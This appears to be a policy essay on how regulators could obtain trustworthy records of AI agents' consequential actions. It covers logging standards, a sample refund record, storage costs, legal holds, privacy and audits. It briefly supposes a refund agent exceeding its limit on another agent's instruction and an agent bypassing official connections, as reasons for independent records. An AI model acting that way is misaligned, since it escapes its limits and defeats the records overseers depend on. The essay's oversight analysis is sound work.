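Another reviewer, reyang, asked whether the generative AI group planned to fill the gaps or had decided they were out of scope. thegoo promised to read the existing proposals. On 1 April lmolkova closed the pull request and invited thegoo to raise any remaining gaps with the conventions group. thegoo hadn't finished reading but agreed to continue the discussion there.

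The two people who redirected the proposal maintained the conventions it would have been built on top of, which might suggest capture. But they gave a good reason, and anyone can check trask's list. Two overlapping sets of conventions would also have made traces harder for an investigator to read. Nobody in the discussion argued against recording overrides or guardrail checks.

The case better shows how much time it takes to change a standard. To continue, thegoo had to study many open proposals and, ideally, attend a regular call that starts at 6 p.m. in Brussels. This is much easier for someone whose employer pays for the work than for a volunteer or a regulator with other duties. The Technical Committee member who moved to Grafana Labs argues that the project's main constraint is a shortage of maintainers, not of ideas or code.

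The overlap was also partial, because trask's list of existing features did not include human overrides or guardrail checks. Those ideas depended on discussions that were still open. A worthwhile field can therefore stay missing for months even if nobody opposes it.

### The case for letting engineers write standards

Engineers know what software can record and how much the recording costs. A committee of lawyers might require every agent's log to contain the model's full reasoning without realizing that an agent's model provider may not supply it. Even aviation regulators leave most of the layout of flight recorder data to industry.

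The European Commission makes a similar argument about JTC 21. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. If JTC 21 had the same rule, it would lose the employees of companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of its technical knowledge.

Expertise is less useful for deciding whose interests should count. *Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma for standards bodies when the legislature leaves questions of values open. They can answer these questions themselves, although they arguably lack the legitimacy, or they can seek agreement among groups with different interests, which may be impossible. An engineer can estimate the cost of storing the recipient of every email, but whether the public's interest in investigating leaks justifies that cost is a question of values.

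Open participation is a stronger defence for OpenTelemetry than for JTC 21. OpenTelemetry has had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry’s Graduation* (2026). A regulator's employee could join the calls and, after 20 contributions in a year, vote in Governance Committee elections. Comments count as contributions, so the employee wouldn't need to write code.

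JTC 21 is harder to join, but companies don't run all of it. The organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumers' organisation has experts in every working group. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope and level of detail. It can still refuse to cite a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one it has cited.

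People who dislike an open standard can also copy and change it, which is called forking. According to OpenTelemetry's charter, unhappy contributors will leave or fork the project if its governance fails. Someone could add an approval field to a copy of the conventions in an afternoon, but persuading vendors to make their products read it would be harder. Until they did, the field would be about as useful for comparisons as one company's XBRL extension. A large vendor can change its own products, so its threat to fork is much more credible than a consumer group's or regulator's.

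### Which explanation fits best

Neglect best explains OpenTelemetry's content defaults. They follow an older engineering habit, the project has published sensible reasons for them, and they seem to lose money for the companies that most obviously profit from the project. Unequal participation helps explain why the approval field is taking so long. There is little evidence of capture, and since most of the project's discussions are public, a campaign against accountability fields would probably have left some trace.

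The evidence of unequal participation is much stronger for JTC 21. Large companies can join several national delegations, pay people to follow the work full time, and edit the international texts that the committee starts from. The push for ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that some companies tried to use these advantages to get easier rules, although much of the evidence about their motives comes from anonymous interviews.

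No comparable evidence is public for the logging standards. Its absence is less reassuring than it is for OpenTelemetry, because the minutes and comments that might contain such evidence are closed to the public. An outsider can't tell whether a company weakened the logging draft, so the fair verdict is "undecidable", much as it is for Zhao's auditor with only the agent's own log.

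## How could regulators get the records they need, and at what cost?

Regulators could require companies to keep a short record of every consequential action, such as one that moves money, sends data outside the company or changes something that is hard to restore. They could do this before OpenTelemetry or JTC 21 adds the missing fields. Storing these records would cost only a few dollars a month, even for a company whose agents take a million actions a day. Protecting privacy and making sure the records are true are harder problems than storage.

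### A compulsory list of fields

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures that could work together: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, real-time monitoring that flags problems, and activity logs for later investigation. It suggests more detailed logs for riskier activities but leaves open how much the law should require.

In May 2026, Singapore convened an international meeting on AI safety. The resulting consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists auditability among ten principles for managing agents. It calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outcomes, and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends logging the full chain of an agent's actions, and reports that AIUC-1, a private standard for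 agents, requires it.

These proposals describe in fairly general terms what logs should cover. A regulator could turn them into a list of fields and leave the layout to industry, as the FAA did for flight recorders in 1997. This is technically feasible because a company's software already has most of the values when a tool runs.

The legal route is harder because the AI Act's logging duty probably doesn't cover a refund agent, so legislators would have to extend it or add a similar duty to consumer or payments law. A list could also encourage companies to stop recording anything that isn't on it.

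### A minimum record for the €4,800 refund

A record of the furniture shop's refund could look like this. The values are invented, and the hashes are shortened here but counted at full length.

| Entry | What an investigator could learn | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| `"time":"2026-03-12T10:14:07.212Z"` | When the agent requested the refund | 34 |
| `"run":"9c41e7..."` | Which run it belonged to | 41 |
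| `"agent":"support_agent/14"`, `"model":"example-model-3"` | Which version of the agent and which model | 53 |
| `"acting_for":"complaints-team"` | Whose authority the agent used | 31 |
| `"tool":"issue_refund"` | What kind of action it was | 22 |
| `"order":"T-20931"`, `"payee":"cust_58213"`, `"amount":4800`, `"currency":"EUR"` | How much money went to whom, and for which order | 70 |
| `"policy":"refunds/7"` | Which version of the refund rules applied | 21 |
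| `"approver":"staff_204"`, `"approval_id":"grant_8841"` | Who approved the refund, and where to check | 50 |
| `"result":"accepted"`, `"refund_id":"R-5512"` | What the payment system replied, and how to find the payment | 41 |
| `"content_ref":"conv_88213"`, `"content_hash":"b70e..."` | Where the conversation is, and whether anyone has changed it | 109 |
| `"writer":"payment-gateway"` | Which component wrote the record | 27 |
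| `"previous_hash":"5e09..."` | Whether anyone has changed earlier records | 83 |
| **Total, with brackets** | | **583** |

The record fills the gaps in the OpenTelemetry trace without including the complaint, the customer's name or the model's reasoning. If nobody approved the refund, the approver field should contain "none", because an empty field could also mean the software failed.

The approval number points to an entry in the authorization server's log. That entry should contain the amount and the customer, so that nobody can reuse an approval for €48 to justify €4,800. Zhao suggests adding such a link between approvals and exact arguments to the IETF's work on agent identity. Regulators still couldn't tell from the link whether the manager understood the request before approving it.

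The payment gateway should write the record, because the agent does not control the gateway. The gateway can check the amount, the customer and the approval itself. It would probably have to rely on the shop's other software to report which versions of the agent and the policy were in use, so those entries are weaker evidence.

### Storing a million records a day

The following estimate compares these records with full transcripts for a much larger company, whose agents take a million actions a day. It assumes that:

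- every action gets a record, even though many actions would not be consequential
- each record takes 1,000 bytes, which allows for longer names and a separate entry if the result arrives late
- each run has 20 actions, making 50,000 runs a day
- each action adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, at four bytes per token
- storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month

| What the company keeps | Per day | Per year | Monthly cost of storing one year's data |
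|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum records | 1 GB | 365 GB | $7 |
| Each transcript, saved once | 4 GB | 1.5 TB | $29 |
| Transcripts repeated at every step | 42 GB | 15.3 TB | $307 |

The last row shows the result if the company records the whole conversation on the trace each time it calls the model. If its agents read long documents and each action adds 10,000 tokens, the two transcript rows become ten times larger, but the minimum records stay the same size.

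Monitoring services tend to charge much more than plain storage services. At an assumed $1 per gigabyte received, a year of minimum records would cost $365, and a year of repeated transcripts would cost $15,330. Connecting the gateway, the authorization server and the agent's software takes engineers' time, so it would probably cost far more than storing the records.

Storage costs are therefore a poor reason to refuse a minimum record. They are also a fairly weak reason to refuse full transcripts, if the company saves each one only once. A better reason to refuse full transcripts is that they contain customers' complaints, employees' messages and business secrets.

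### Checking that the records are true

A compulsory record can still be false or missing. Zhao recommends that standards call for each company to name a second writer of records for every class of consequential action, and to compare the two sets of records routinely. For the shop, the second writer could be the payment company for refunds and the mail gateway for emails. It should keep only the fields needed to check the company's claims.

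Chan and colleagues see providers of tools and services as natural candidates to supply records, because these providers already have reasons to study how agents use their systems. A bank could also refuse requests from agents without a recognised identifier. That might help regulators get records of agents that no company operates as a service, such as one a person builds from a downloadable model.

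One weakness is that an agent can avoid the official connection by using a website as a person would. Another is that if important services accept agents only from certified companies, people may have to use those companies even if their logging is intrusive. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting the requirement to high-risk services.

A regulator could also test live systems. An inspector could pose as a shop's customer, obtain a refund of a known amount, and then ask the shop for the record. A missing field or a wrong amount would be easy to spot. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assurance framework modelled on aviation's graded certification. Under a similar scheme for records, an agent that controls a power grid would face tougher tests than one that pays refunds.

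Regulators should test the auditors too. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, then deleting some fields or whole records. A good auditor should find the violations that the remaining evidence proves and answer "undecidable" when the evidence can't settle the question.

Live tests can move real money, so the regulator and the payment company would need a way to reverse the payments. A company that recognises the inspector's account could log that run more carefully than its other runs. A pass applies only to the version tested, and companies can change their agents every week, so much of the testing would have to be automated.

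### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A company could delete conversations after a short time, keep the minimum records for longer, and suspend deletion to protect evidence when an incident occurs, which is called a legal hold. A broad hold can cause a lot of trouble, as it did in the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in 2023.

The Times and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's past answers because some might have reproduced their articles. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

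OpenAI had not committed to doing so by 13 May. Judge Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) then required it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that when OpenAI asked for the order to be changed a few days later, the court considered it too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

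The duty to save new data ended on 26 September, after four and a half months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep most of what it had already saved, but not chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving output from accounts associated with a list of web domains that the news organisations had identified. This was much closer to a targeted hold. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the saved data.

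The court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million de-identified logs, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. The sample allegedly had so many redactions that the court called it unusable, according to Sizov (2026) in the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

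In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The hold affected many people who had no connection to the lawsuit. It also gave companies a reason to keep fewer records. The order did not affect business customers with a "Zero Data Retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or answers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) described organisations rushing to adopt such agreements. If the furniture shop had one, an investigator could not get a copy of the agent's conversation from the model provider.

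### Aiming a hold at the right conversations

Minimum records could make legal holds much narrower. A regulator could search these records and order the shop to preserve only the conversations behind refunds above €1,000 that version 14 of its agent paid in March. Nobody would have to keep or read the other customers' complaints.

But if the shop deletes conversations after 30 days and the first complaint arrives after 60, the record will show who approved the refund but not what the agent read beforehand. Chan and colleagues warn that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to be kept long after that.

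A law could reduce the problem by requiring companies to preserve conversations as soon as they receive a complaint or notice a serious error, without waiting for an order. But this would depend on the company recognising the error, which it might prefer not to do. Gradual harms, such as when an agent rejects slightly too many older applicants, might not trigger any complaints. For uses that carry this risk, regulators would probably need companies to keep records for longer by default.

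### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. An agent's logs can easily contain personal data, especially if the agent can open a company's files. A company that stores every conversation in case a regulator asks for one would struggle to argue that it needs them all.

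Spanish regulators have issued guidance on both limiting logs and keeping them. In February 2026, the data protection authority (AEPD) published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. According to Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI*, the AEPD asks companies to limit agents' logs, replace names with codes and set retention periods, while still keeping agents traceable. The country's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a separate guide on the logs that the AI Act requires. It covers integrity, traceability and deletion, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides to Support Compliance*.

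A short compulsory list could help companies satisfy both. If a law requires a company to keep 12 groups of fields, the company has a clear reason to keep those and less reason to keep anything else. A legal duty to keep data also generally limits a customer's right to have it deleted.

Codes and hashes reduce the privacy risk but do not remove it. The customer code `cust_58213` is still personal data, because the shop can look up the name. If the shop deletes a conversation, an investigator cannot recover it from its hash. Hashing an amount together with a secret random value would stop outsiders from guessing the amount, but an investigator would need both the secret and the original amount to check the hash. The regulator should therefore require the amount itself.

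Real-time monitoring is another option, since software can block a suspicious refund without storing the conversation. Chan and colleagues note that some cloud providers already monitor for abuse while promising not to keep logs. However, monitoring can catch only problems that the software recognises at the time, and if it misses one, investigators have little evidence to examine.

### Surveillance of employees

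A manager at the shop could also use the log of approvals to see how many refunds each employee approved, how quickly, and at what hours. If employees use agents for most of their tasks, the agents' records could reveal almost everything the employees do at work.

Staff codes help protect employees if someone outside their line of management holds the list matching codes to names. The law could also limit the use of the records for discipline, much as aviation rules limit the use of cockpit recordings. Neither protection works well in a shop with one manager, where everybody knows who `staff_204` is. The employer also needs the list to investigate fraud, so workers would have to trust it not to use the list for anything else.

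### Trade secrets and theft

An agent's instructions might reveal how a company sets prices, or the largest refund it will pay to avoid an argument. Chan and colleagues suggest varying access by how much detail a person can see and how many records they can open. At the shop, this could mean:

- totals for a regulator studying how common large refunds are
- records with coded names for an inspector checking approvals
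- names and full conversations for an investigator who shows a strong need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator

These tiers do not help when the secret is itself the evidence. To find out whether the shop told its agent to ignore a €500 limit, the investigator has to read the instructions. The company would have to trust the regulator to keep them confidential, and the public would have to trust the regulator's account of them.

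Tiers also don't stop a thief who breaks into the storage. The best protection is to hold less data, which is why the SEC took names out of the Consolidated Audit Trail. But an independent record means a second organisation holds some of the same data and could lose it. A thief who stole both the minimum records and the customer list would learn who had received refunds and how much they got, but not what they had complained about.

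### Small companies

A large bank can assign a team to log its agents' actions, while a shop with five employees will probably use whatever logging its software includes. Chan and colleagues suggest that a law could apply only to companies above a certain size, and that public money could support free tools for the rest.

Employee numbers are a poor threshold for agents, because five people can run thousands of them. A better threshold might be the amount of money the agents move or the number of consequential actions they take. The law could also place most of the duty on companies that sell agent software, so that small customers get the record by default. That would not cover a business that assembles its own agent from free components, and the extra duty could make it harder for small software companies to compete with large ones.

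### Revising the list

Agents are changing quickly, so a list of required records written now could be out of date within a year. Chan and colleagues favour exploring voluntary standards before writing rules into law, because companies can learn which measures work. But voluntary standards miss the companies that most want to avoid scrutiny. As a compromise, the law could require records of a few general facts, such as the action, its arguments and its approver, and let a regulator revise the other requirements every year.

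An investigation body could tell the regulator which fields to add to the list. It would examine serious incidents and publish the questions it couldn't answer because a field was missing. For example, if a refund agent exceeded its limit because another agent had told it to, the next version of the list might include the source of each instruction.

An investigative body would need the power to demand records, which METR lacked, and enough money not to depend on computing credits from the company it is investigating. Companies would probably cooperate more if the body did not assign blame, as in aviation investigations under Annex 13. But a regulator seeking a fine would then have to collect some of the same evidence separately.

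A law could set a deadline for the regulator to accept each recommendation or publicly explain why it refuses, to avoid a delay like the one that followed the NTSB's recommendations on the 737.

Governments could also pay public-interest engineers to work on the standards, proposing the missing fields and writing the code that fills them in. At an assumed €150,000 a year each, ten engineers would cost €1.5 million a year, slightly less than the EU's average annual grant to the organisation that represents small businesses in standard-setting. The engineers would still be a minority on most committees, and some might later want jobs at the companies whose proposals they had opposed.

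### Purchasing rules and liability

Public bodies can ask for better records whenever they buy an agent, usually without a new law. Zhao recommends that buyers ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditors can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent does not write. A hospital could also ask to see the record of a test action before signing the contract.

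Government purchasing rules directly affect only companies that want to sell to public agencies, though other buyers may benefit from the telemetry fields those companies add. Strict rules may also drive away small suppliers.

Another incentive is to count good records in a company's favour when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues compare this to American health-privacy law, under which following recognised practices can reduce fines. The reward may not be enough if the record would prove that the company was at fault. A regulator could then treat the absence of a required record as evidence against the company, so that companies gain nothing by losing it. But this would also punish companies that lost a log by accident, so they should be allowed to show what happened with other evidence, such as the bank's record of the payment.
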